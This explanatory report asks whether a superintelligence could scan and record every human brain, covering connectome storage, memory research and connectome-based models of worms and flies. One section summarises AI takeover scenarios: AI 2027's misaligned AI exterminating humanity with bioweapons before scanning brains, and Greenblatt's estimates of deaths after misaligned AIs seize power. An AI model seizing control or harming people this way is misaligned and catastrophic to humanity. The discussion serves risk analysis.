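# Could a superintelligent system record every human mind by scanning brains?

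## What would it mean to record a human mind, and who has proposed doing it to everyone?

Recording a human mind by brain scanning would mean copying the physical structure of a person's brain into digital data, in enough detail to capture that person's memories, skills and character. The idea assumes that the brain stores these things in lasting physical structure, above all in the connections between its cells. Researchers have mapped the connections of whole fruit fly brains, but in humans they have imaged only about one cubic millimetre at comparable detail. Several writers on artificial intelligence have described a future in which a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, takes control of the world and stores scans of everyone's brains instead of keeping people alive.

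### What there is to record

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres and contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry and process its signals. A neuron has a cell body, typically 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre across, and two kinds of branches. Its dendrites collect signals from other neurons. Its axon, a single fibre that divides many times, carries the neuron's own signals away, sometimes across the brain. The finest axons are about 50 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so more than a thousand would fit side by side across a human hair.

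A synapse, the contact through which one neuron signals to another, is a few hundred nanometres across. Its strength varies and changes with learning. A human brain has an estimated 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. According to an essay by the writer Jaekl, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), a cubic millimetre of brain tissue contains some 50,000 neurons and 130 million synapses. At that density, a whole brain would contain about 1.6 × 10^14 synapses, towards the lower end of the range.

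A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and every synapse between them. It can be stored as a list of which neuron contacts which. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so recording the two neurons at each synapse would take around ten bytes, or 1 to 10 petabytes for all of a person's synapses (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). The images needed to compile that list take up far more storage.

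The size of the scan data depends on the width of the voxel, the three-dimensional pixel of a scan, which sets the smallest feature that can be seen. A hospital MRI scanner typically has voxels about a millimetre wide, and each would contain all of Jaekl's 130 million synapses. Following a 50-nanometre axon through packed tissue requires voxels much narrower than the axon. At 10 nanometres per voxel, one brain comes to about 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, put the storage for a human brain at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes), which works out at roughly two bytes per voxel before compression.

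### Preserving, scanning and running

The word "uploading" tends to cover three different jobs: preservation, scanning and emulation. Each can succeed where the next one fails.

Preservation means fixing a brain's physical structure so that it stops decaying, without reading it. JohnGreer (2021), in *Notes on Robert McIntyre’s Brain Preservation Talk at the Long Now Foundation*, reports a test of success from McIntyre, who runs the brain preservation company Nectome. McIntyre treats preservation as a function from living brains to preserved ones, and the function must be injective, meaning that any two brains that differ before preservation still differ afterward. No real procedure can fully meet this test, because any procedure will lose some molecular detail. A usable version would cover only the differences that matter to memory and character, which requires knowing which differences those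 are.

McIntyre's favourite precedent is DNA. The San Diego Frozen Zoo began storing the DNA of animal species in 1972, decades before anyone could read a genome. The first human genome was completed in 2003 by a project that cost 2.7 billion dollars, and the price has since dropped to about a thousand dollars. So it can make sense to store first and read later. But McIntyre also pointed out that nobody could store DNA with confidence until biologists had discovered its structure, and that condition is harder to meet for brains. JohnGreer objects that it is odd to call information preserved if nobody can ever read the differences. McIntyre guessed that reading preserved brains was about 70 years away. A superintelligence might shorten that a great deal, but it would not have recorded any minds until it could read the fixed brains in its archive.

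Scanning turns the structure into digital data. In the usual laboratory method, researchers chemically fix the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A successful scan shows which two neurons each synapse joins and includes enough detail to tell how strongly the synapse acts. But electron microscopes reveal little about which molecules are where, and as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, molecules such as receptors and ion channels help set the strength of a synapse and the excitability of a neuron. A scan could therefore record all the wiring correctly and still lack something the person depended on.

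One great advantage of scanning fixed tissue is that the imaging can take as long as necessary, because the tissue doesn't move or change as a living brain does. Only preservation is urgent, since decay begins soon after the heart stops.

Emulation means running the result. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation, following a 2008 framework by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it may do so by any internal means. An emulation produces those outputs by carrying out the same internal causal processes as the original, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

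Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the actual memory trace or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

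This matters for the idea of recording everyone, because a superintelligence would have an easier substitute. It could train models on the messages, videos and medical records of billions of people without scanning their brains. The models might fool those people's relatives, but they would still be simulations, and recording a mind in the sense used here requires more than a simulation.

How much more depends partly on how emulation is defined. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "minimal brain emulation", the minimum standard a model must meet to count as an emulation. Meeting it does not guarantee faithfulness, which is measured separately by how well the model's predictions match the biological original. Their scales range from random connections and a single type of neuron to a complete and verified connectome, diverse cell types, connections that grow and are pruned, and interacting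 systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals that shift how whole circuits behave. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the neurons.

Their method starts with recordings of the living brain's activity, which researchers use to set the model's parameters and later to check the model. If someone is scanned after death and no such recordings exist, the modeller has only the brain's structure and must infer from it how each neuron behaved. Many parameters will then be poorly constrained unless general rules linking structure to function can fill the gap.

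Running an emulation is also expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an analysis of whether emulations could compete with ordinary AI, estimates that one emulation would need the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) and cost 20,000 to 80,000 dollars an hour. At the lower price, emulating all of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people would cost about 166 trillion dollars an hour, more than the world economy produces in a year. Those are prices for human industry and may mean little to a superintelligence with its own factories, but they show why an AI might scan everyone's brain and still run very few emulations.

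### Who has described doing it to everyone

The best-known version is a brief passage in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development with two endings, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. In the "race" ending, the United States and China rush ahead with systems whose goals their makers have failed to control. By mid-2030 a single AI, Consensus-1, runs a robot economy that has spread over much of the planet, and the remaining humans are in its way. It releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until nearly everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains and keep the copies "for future study or revival". A footnote reads: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The scans end up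 in a memory bank, alongside genomes and scans of other species.

In the scenario, the killing comes before the scanning, so billions of brains start to decay within the same few hours, in homes, streets and vehicles all over the world. The scenario doesn't specify a scanning method, voxel size or timetable, but it does give the AI enormous resources, with factories already making a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

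Critics have mostly focused on other parts of the story. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that the bioweapon attack would probably fail to wipe people out cleanly, because a world with such advanced technology would also have better air filtering, faster detection of new pathogens and stronger immune defences. He does not dispute the brain scanning. He notes that the scenario's infographic has mind uploading available by 2029, and argues that people could therefore move into robot bodies and keep backups on Mars. Both AI 2027 and Buterin's response treat uploading as feasible without arguing for it.

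In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discusses uploading as a way for an AI to preserve people using few resources. Greenblatt asks what fraction of people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, and guesses about half in expectation. Much of the danger comes from industrial growth that destroys the conditions for human life as a by-product. An AI that cared about people even slightly might spend resources to prevent these deaths. Preserving the Earth would take the most, though probably still less than one billionth of the resources the AI will eventually control. Sheltering physical humans would take less, and keeping people only as uploads would take less still, perhaps one trillionth. Greenblatt counts uploading people without their consent as death if they would object to it on reflection.

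The fractions are easy to misread because they compare the resources required with everything the AI could ever reach in space. A commenter under the notes pointed out that a billionth of the reachable galaxies could still be a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars. By the same arithmetic, a trillionth is a hundred million stars. But the scanning would have to happen when the AI has just taken over and has only one planet's industry, or fairly soon after.

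Greenblatt's version is technically easier than the one in *AI 2027* in one respect, because people can stay alive until they are scanned and no brain decays while waiting. But the low estimate of what uploading would require implicitly assumes fast scanning. Greenblatt reckons that keeping physical humans alive would mainly delay the AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. If scanning everyone took decades, and the AI had to keep people alive in the meantime, uploading would no longer be the less demanding option.

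The idea also appears in looser form in online discussions of whether an indifferent AI might spare anyone. One participant tentatively attributed a version of it to people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long known for its pessimism about AI. In this version, the AI saves some human brain states on a hard drive in case it later meets aliens who would trade for them. The same participant doubted that an AI would stop at that, because storing copies and keeping humans alive would both take a tiny share of the resources available in the cosmos. An AI with enough reason to keep the copies should therefore have enough reason to keep the people.

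Alexei Turchin, who posts as avturchin, paid more attention to timing. In a debate that followed Turchin's October 2024 argument that AI would have reasons to save humans, Turchin said that scanning brains would be expensive for a very young AI, so it might need to keep people around until it was richer. Another participant replied that preservation should be very cheap even while scanning is expensive, and named cryonics (storage at very low temperature) and plastination (replacing the tissue's water and fat with plastic). This exchange comes closest to a practical plan, in which the AI preserves everyone's brain now and scans them when it can afford to. Neither participant estimated how many brains an AI could preserve in a day, or in what condition.

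All of these writers assume that the recording can be done, and none tries to show that it can. They are arguing about other questions, such as what an AI would want or how many people would die.

To show that every human mind could be recorded by scanning brains, one would have to establish five things. The structure that a scan can capture must contain enough information to specify the person. That structure must still be intact when the preservative or the scanner reaches it. Some instrument must be able to read it, and software must be able to trace it without mistakes that matter. The work must finish before the tissue decays or, for people still alive, before they die of something else. And it must cover everyone. The first condition concerns brains in general, so if it fails, it fails for the whole population. Decay and distance would exclude only some people, but a method that worked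 on 99 people in every hundred would still miss about 83 million.

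## How much neural detail makes up one particular person?

Telling one person apart from everyone else alive takes only 33 bits, and a fingerprint supplies more than that. Recording the person's mind takes vastly more, because the record has to contain what that person remembers and can do. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) defines an individual emulation as one that keeps most of a particular brain's memories and skills, and whose activity resembles that brain's more than any other's. It also describes a "species generic" emulation, which would behave and learn like a human being without being anyone in particular. The detail that makes up a person is whatever turns a generic human emulation into an individual one.

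A scan wouldn't need to record every atom if brains have what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that details below some size don't affect what happens at larger sizes. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and fades without following its atoms, but they can't ignore the small eddies in a turbulent fluid, because those keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has a cut-off somewhere between atoms and whole regions, and accept that emulation would be infeasible without one.

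### From regions to molecules

The roadmap ranks eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme John Fiala presented at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. Level 1 describes information processing in the abstract, level 11 goes down to quantum interactions, and the biological candidates lie in between.

Regional wiring is the coarsest level of detail. A map of 100,000 brain regions and the 10 million links between them would fit in about 30 megabytes. Most of that layout is common to all humans. The map might show that a stroke had destroyed somebody's speech areas, but each region would contain nearly a million neurons, so the map would miss anything the person had learned through changes to individual neurons.

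The connectome adds which neurons connect to each other. Level 4 of the roadmap combines this wiring with the strength of each synapse and the firing properties of each neuron. If a memory consists of strong connections between particular neurons, this is the first level that would show it. Level 5 adds receptors and ion channels (proteins that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane), and could distinguish two neurons that have the same shape and inputs but behave differently. Levels 6 to 9 add the cell's chemical state: the concentrations of proteins and smaller molecules, the activity of genes, and the form and location of each protein complex.

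A scan of dead tissue would miss the brain's momentary electrical activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that working memory would disappear with it, so the emulated person would probably have amnesia for the time just before the scan.

| Detail | Roadmap level | What it would add about a person | Storage for one brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional wiring | 2 | Overall layout and large injuries | 30 megabytes |
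| Connectome and synaptic strengths | 4 | Each neuron's partners and their influence on it | 8 petabytes |
| Receptors and ion channels | 5 | How each neuron and synapse responds | 10 petabytes |
| Chemical state | 6 to 9 | Protein levels, gene activity, molecular switches | 1,000 to 1,000,000 petabytes |
| Every molecule's position and motion | 10 | Any difference that chemistry can make | 3 × 10^11 petabytes |

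In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would need detail at levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Fiala considered level 4 the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual, while others put the minimum at level 5. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which biological details are necessary as an unresolved question.

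### Memory after electrical silence

Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes have to stop a patient's circulation. To protect the brain, they first cool the patient, often to below 20 °C. In *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001) monitored the brain waves of 109 such patients during cooling. On average, the activity broke up into bursts at 24.4 °C and stopped at 17.8 °C. Patients varied widely, and only a temperature below 12.5 °C or more than 50 minutes of cooling guaranteed that the activity had stopped.

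These patients generally wake up with their memories. *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs* (Percy, Widman and colleagues, 2009) reports on questionnaires sent to 45 people with mentally demanding jobs whose circulation had stopped for 17 to 54 minutes. The 29 who replied rated their present abilities 3.01 on average, where 3 meant "not much change" since before surgery, and their relatives or other informants rated them 3.00. People who had noticed a decline may have been less likely to reply, and a questionnaire can miss small losses. *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* (Chau, Friedman and colleagues) reports on tests given before and after surgery, which found deficits, including some in memory. But these were about as common among the 33 patients who had aortic surgery without circulatory arrest as among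 the 29 who had it.

The brain's electrical silence may not always be complete. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025) reports usable recordings from nine patients, three of whom showed slow delta waves while their circulation was stopped. But all three had flat recordings in the five minutes before and the five minutes after, so their brains still went through periods without detectable activity. Electrodes on the forehead can't rule out faint activity deep in the brain. Even so, a memory that needed normal electrical activity to persist should not survive this treatment.

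A brain at 18 °C still has all its proteins in place, so circulatory arrest does not settle whether memory depends on wiring or on molecules. Some chemistry also continues at that temperature, a problem that deeper cold avoids. *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, can survive vitrification, in which antifreeze chemicals let tissue cool to a glass-like solid without ice, and trained worms kept what they had learned after revival. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), co-written by one of the original experimenters, notes that nobody has independently replicated the result. If the result holds, a static arrangement of matter is enough to store a simple memory in a worm, but that arrangement includes the molecules as well as the connections.

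Drugs that block the production of new proteins disrupt a memory when given around the time of training. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports that the same treatment has no effect on recall when given six or more days later, so by then the memory seems to rest on something fairly stable.

### Finding a memory in cells and synapses

Neuroscientists call the lasting physical trace of a memory an engram. In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT reported making neurons in mice sensitive to light if they were active during a frightening experience. The neurons were in the hippocampus, which helps form new memories. Later, in a harmless cage, the mice froze in fear when the researchers shone light on those neurons. Since then researchers have erased selected memories in animals, created artificial ones and linked separate ones together.

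Activating the right group of neurons can bring a memory back, and disabling the group can take the memory away, but these results don't show what about those neurons holds the memory. The light used to activate them may only trigger recall of something stored across a much wider network.

A 2015 experiment by Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues tested whether a learned skill depends on particular synapses. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions on a neuron's branches that grow when their synapses strengthen. The team gave mice a light-sensitive protein that collected in recently enlarged spines. Using light to shrink the spines that had grown while a mouse learned a movement task disrupted the skill, but shrinking spines that had grown during a different task did not. This is about as direct as evidence for synaptic storage gets, although it concerns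 a newly learned skill and not a memory that has lasted for years.

The same year, Tomás Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues trained mice to fear a cage by shocking them in it, then immediately gave them a drug that blocks protein production. The mice later showed no fear of the cage, and their engram cells lacked the usual strengthening of synapses. Yet stimulating those cells with light still made the mice freeze. The engram cells had kept their preferential connections with one another, and the team proposed that this pattern of connections holds the memory, while synaptic strength affects how easily the animal can retrieve it. If they are right, scanning a memory would be easier, because it is easier to detect which neurons are connected than to measure how strong their connections are.

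A synapse in dead tissue transmits nothing, so researchers have to infer its strength from its appearance in a scan. To test whether this works, Simone Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded the signals between connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then found the same synapses under an electron microscope. Larger synapses produced stronger signals. According to the University of Zurich, the team also showed that a synapse can release several packets of transmitter at once from different sites, not just one packet as textbooks had held. Strength therefore depends on how many sites release transmitter, how often they do, and the receptors on the receiving neuron. Size tracks strength because these features tend to grow together.

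But synapses also change size without any apparent learning. *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a review, reports that these spontaneous changes have led some theorists to look for memory in the connections of a whole network instead of in individual synapses. Still, larger synapses last longer than small ones, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite studies in which most spines in adult brains persisted for months. A decades-old memory presumably survives much synaptic turnover, perhaps because many synapses hold overlapping parts of it.

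### Claims that memory is stored elsewhere

David Glanzman, a neuroscientist at UCLA, argues that long-term memory is not stored at the synapse. In experiments reported in 2014, his group took pairs of neurons from *Aplysia*, a sea slug, and treated them in a dish with serotonin, which imitates training. The neurons grew new contacts. When the group chemically reversed the effect, the number of contacts returned to its starting value, but the surviving ones were a mixture of old and new. Live slugs that seemed to have lost a learned response regained it after brief extra training, too little to teach an untrained slug. Glanzman concluded that the memory had persisted outside particular synapses, probably in the cell nucleus.

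Four years later the group injected RNA from slugs that had received electric shocks into slugs that had not. The recipients then kept their siphons withdrawn for longer when touched, as shocked slugs do. RNA from unshocked slugs did not have this effect. Blocking DNA methylation, a chemical marking that helps control which genes are active, prevented the change.

Ryan told reporters that he didn't think the group had transferred a memory, and that something in the extract might be flipping a basic switch in the animal's behaviour. The slug had become jumpier, which is a general change. The experiment does not indicate how RNA could encode something as specific as a route through a maze. The 2014 result is harder to dismiss but compatible with Ryan's idea that a pattern of connections can outlast the strength of its synapses, at least if enough of the original contacts remained.

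The effects of cold raise similar doubts. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite experiments in which spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappeared in the cold and grew back in the same places after warming. Something must have marked those places while the spines were gone. If human spines do the same, a brain that cooled before chemical fixation might appear to have lost connections that it could have restored.

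The cognitive scientist Charles Gallistel argues that memory is stored in molecules inside neurons, because synaptic strengths are poorly suited to storing quantities such as durations. He relies on an experiment at Lund University in which Fredrik Johansson and colleagues trained Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, to pause their firing after a set delay. The researchers stimulated the cells' inputs directly, so the timing could not have come from the network upstream. Changes in synaptic strength alone don't easily explain how the cells learned the delay. But the delays were fractions of a second and Purkinje cells are very specialised, so the experiment is far from showing that the brain stores a person's memories of their life this way.

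The chemist Roger Tsien proposed in 2013 that very old memories are stored in the pattern of holes in perineuronal nets, mesh-like coatings around some neurons. He reasoned that proteins in the nets may last for years, while those in synapses are constantly replaced. In an earlier experiment, Nadine Gogolla and colleagues dissolved the nets in the amygdala, a region important for fear, in adult mice. The mice could still learn to fear a sound, but training that normally only suppresses such a fear could now erase it. The nets there appear to have a different role from the one Tsien proposed, protecting fear memories that can form without them.

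In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators, including neuropeptides, and considered modelling their effects probably crucial because these chemicals influence mood, learning and perception. A chemical that drifts away within seconds or minutes is unlikely to store a memory for decades. But the receptors that respond to it could well differ between people in lasting ways, and so could temperament.

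Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, can also excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and some insulate axons, which affects the timing of signals. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation would need at least ten times as much storage if glial processing turns out to be fine-grained. An electron microscope would capture the shapes of glia along with the neurons, but not RNA, most receptors or the chemical marks on DNA. If Glanzman or Gallistel is right, the connectome is the wrong thing to record, but a scan with enough molecular annotation (labels showing which molecules are where) might still succeed.

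### What neuroscientists think

In 2016 a group of prominent engram researchers wrote that there was a clear consensus that engrams are stored in specific assemblies of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues checked this claim by surveying 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 were contributors to COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About three-quarters finished the questionnaire.

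Of those who answered, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. Respondents agreed less on more specific questions. Most thought a scan would have to measure subcellular structures about 500 nanometres across, and most thought it could ignore atomic-level details, but they reached no clear consensus on the scales in between. A majority thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, information that an ordinary electron microscope scan mostly lacks.

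Survey respondents then considered a brain preserved under ideal conditions by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically before storing it in the cold. Their median estimate was a 41 percent chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Few respondents seem to have held a view close to that median, since the answers clustered around 75 percent and around 10 percent. The median was 30 percent among the memory specialists and 50 percent among the conference group, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance.

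The median respondent gave modellers a 40 percent chance of building a full emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour if they had only the preserved brain and general recordings from other members of the species. That rose to 62 percent if they also had recordings made from the same animal while it was alive. There would be no such recordings for the dead in *AI 2027*. The median respondent gave even odds that the first human emulation would exist by about 2125.

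These are opinions, and the sample wasn't random. Only 12 percent of the invited specialists and 7 percent of the conference contributors responded. Kendziorra also works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preservation. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have especially attracted enthusiasts for brain preservation. Some respondents who agreed with the majority about synapses added comments such as "wild speculation".

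The 40 percent is the chance that the method would work, not the share of people it would work for. The uncertainty is mostly about how human brains store memories, and they presumably all do it in much the same way. If the sceptical camp is right, perfect structural scans of all eight billion people might not be enough to recover any of them.

### How many bytes a person would take up

If the majority is right that a person consists mainly of connections and their strengths, the size of the record depends on how many bits it takes to record each synapse.

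Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a tiny block of rat hippocampus to estimate how many bits a synapse's strength could store. They compared pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair had experienced the same signals, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely the brain sets it. In 17 such pairs from three animals, the sizes typically varied by about 8 percent. Spine heads in the block ranged over a factor of 60 in volume. With 8 percent variation, that range contains 26 distinguishable sizes, if sizes count as distinguishable when an observer would tell them apart correctly 69 percent of the time. Since 2^4.7 is about 26, each synapse could hold about 4.7 bits.

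Members of the same group later revised the method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They sorted the spines into non-overlapping bins and arrived at 24 sizes, or 4.1 to 4.6 bits. They used the same tissue and only ten pairs, and the count of 24 has a margin of error of more than five either way.

Data from mouse cortex suggest a lower number. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) examined 160 cases in which one neuron connected to another through exactly two synapses. The two synapses tended to be both small or both large, but their sizes were otherwise unrelated. The remaining variation may be spontaneous fluctuation. If so, the two neurons' shared history accounts for at most one bit per synapse, and recording the exact size would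 mostly preserve noise. The pattern disappeared when the team included synapses from other kinds of neuron, so it may not apply to the cortex in general.

The dispute makes little difference to storage, because most of the bits go on the 37-bit addresses. If the list groups synapses by the neuron that sends the signal, each entry needs only one address, that of the receiving neuron, and a strength:

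1.5 × 10^14 synapses × (37 + 4.7) bits ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 bits ≈ 0.8 petabytes

One person's neural connections and their strengths come to roughly one petabyte of data, or about five petabytes if the brain has 10^15 synapses. Using one bit for each synapse's strength instead of 4.7 only reduces the one-petabyte estimate to 0.7 petabytes. The total for 8.3 billion people would be around seven billion petabytes.

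Compression could shrink the addresses. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that the information in a connection depends on how many partners were possible. If a typical axon could reach only 100,000 neurons, 17 bits would identify each partner, and the whole record would take about 0.4 petabytes.

The record should probably also include each synapse's position, because a synapse near the cell body can affect a neuron differently from one at the tip of a dendrite. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) describes models in which each synapse has coordinates and a size as well as partners. Storing every position to the nearest 10 nanometres, without compression, would take another 70 bits per synapse and bring the total to about 2 petabytes.

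Recording molecules could add far more data. Measuring 100 different proteins at every synapse, with one byte for each, would add 15 petabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom's protein level, which tracks a thousand kinds of molecule in each of 10^16 small compartments, comes to 10,000 petabytes. The raw images of a whole brain are still far larger, at around two million petabytes.

Much of the molecular detail may not need recording separately for each person. A neuron's receptors and channels depend partly on its type. If there were 4,000 types of neuron, a 12-bit label on each neuron would add only about 130 gigabytes, and one reference table could describe each type for the entire population. A person's genome, which would show their variants of each protein, takes less than two gigabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom consider giving every emulated person the same spinal cord. The emulated person might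 spend some months relearning how to move, as patients do in rehabilitation, but people with spinal injuries don't lose their identity.

Recording less detail depends on having good structure-to-function rules, which predict how a neuron or synapse behaves from its appearance and molecules. These rules can fill in details that people share or that follow reliably from a visible feature, but they can't recover a molecular difference that experience produced in one person if it left no trace in the scan.

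## Can anyone yet predict what a brain does from its wiring?

Researchers can test how well wiring alone predicts what a brain does in animals whose connectomes they already have. They build a computer model from the connectome, fill in whatever the connectome leaves out, and compare the model with the living animal. So far, these models have done well at predicting what some fruit fly circuits do, but poorly for the worm *C. elegans*. They have not yet recovered anything that a particular animal had learned.

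### The worm

*C. elegans* should be the easiest case, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have known its wiring since 1986. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured how signals travel between these neurons. The researchers used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded which others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment. Their model took the number of synapses in each connection from the connectome and the connection's sign (whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron) from gene-expression data. The rest came from standard assumptions about how neurons respond.

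Pairs that the model expected to respond strongly did tend to respond more than others. But the model predicted the size of each response so badly that guessing the average every time would have been more accurate (its R² was below zero). The team then set the strength and sign of every connection in the wiring diagram to whatever best matched the measured responses. The fit improved but was still poor, which suggests that some signals were travelling by routes not in the diagram.

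One such route is neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift from one neuron to others without crossing a synapse. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it set off strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay quiet. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or disappeared. The wiring also predicted the mutants' signals somewhat better than those of normal worms, though still poorly. Some of the peptide signals took effect in less than a second, so they do more than slowly change the animal's overall state.

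An electron microscope scan would miss this second network, but a scan with molecular annotation might not. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* drafted a map of it from gene-expression data and tests of which peptides fit which receptors, and found that it is dense. Randi and colleagues suggest that peptides may be especially useful in a tiny animal, because they have to diffuse to their targets. In a human brain, they may act more slowly or more locally.

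Some of the mismatch may also come from the study's methods. The worms were immobilised and came from an unusually sluggish strain, and the model's assumptions about timing could be wrong. But many pairs of neurons that share a synapse showed no reliable response to each other, and that discrepancy doesn't depend on any model.

### The fly

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons, but models of its brain have done better, at least on simple behaviours. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models 127,400 neurons from one fly's connectome. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. All the neurons have the same electrical properties. Software predicted from electron microscope images which transmitter each neuron releases, and the team used this to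 set whether it excites or inhibits others. They adjusted only one number, the strength assigned to every synapse.

They tested the model on feeding. A fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar, and the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies to see which would trigger this movement. The model had predicted that 11 types would, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about roughly 95 percent of the types, but always predicting no movement would have been right for 87 percent, since only 14 types triggered it. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm. Its behavior depended on the actual wiring. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated the proboscis motor neuron in every simulation with the original connection strengths, but in only one of 100 simulations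 with shuffled strengths.

One neuron type, Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. It probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Neurons in the model are silent until something drives them, and inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect. Another type the model missed, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues applied the same settings, without tuning, to another fly's connectome, which also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. They chose 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and wrote down the criteria for success before each test. Seven of the pathways passed. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 percent of its target neuron's input.

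Several of the failures had identifiable causes. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's emergency take-off, didn't activate its motor neuron, because in a real fly the two are joined partly by electrical synapses, which the connectome lacks. The pathway worked when the team added an electrical connection by hand. Other pathways worked only with ongoing background activity. But even weak background activity pushed the sugar response below its passing mark, so switching it on everywhere didn't solve the problem.

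### Why the same wiring can behave differently

Even a circuit of two neurons shows why wiring alone is not enough to predict activity. Suppose neuron A receives an outside input of 1 and excites neuron B, which connects back to A. The scan shows ten synapses in each direction, but not whether B excites or inhibits A, or how strong each synapse is.

Let each neuron's activity settle at the sum of its inputs, and let *w* be the total strength of ten synapses. Then B's activity is *w* times A's, and A's activity is 1 plus or minus *w* times B's. Solving these gives

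A = 1 / (1 − *w*²) if B excites A, and A = 1 / (1 + *w*²) if B inhibits A.

| B's effect on A | Strength of ten synapses (*w*) | A's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibits | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Excites | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Excites | 0.9 | 5.26 |
| Excites | 1.1 | Rises to the neuron's maximum and stays there after the input ends |

All four circuits have the same connectome. The first dampens its input, the next two amplify it, and the last works as a switch that stays on. The formula doesn't apply to the last circuit, because activity grows on every trip round the loop until the neurons can't fire any faster. The strength of a synapse differs by less than a quarter between the last two rows.

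The same thing happened in Minnick and colleagues' fly model. Flies store odour memories in the mushroom body, where an odour normally activates 5 to 10 percent of the main cells. In the model, each of two odours activated 68 percent of them, and largely the same cells responded most strongly to both. The cells kept firing after the odour had gone. When the team reduced the output of one class of neuron earlier in the smell pathway to 15 percent of its original strength, a typical odour activated about 7 percent of the cells.

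The model could hold a memory specific to one odour only after this change. To imitate learning, the team weakened the synapses that carried the response to one odour. With the original settings, the response to the other odour dropped just as much. After the correction, the response to an unrelated odour fell only 13 to 28 percent as much as the response to the trained one. The model also had a large neuron exciting the mushroom body's cells, which it inhibits in real flies, because the software had misidentified the neuron's transmitter.

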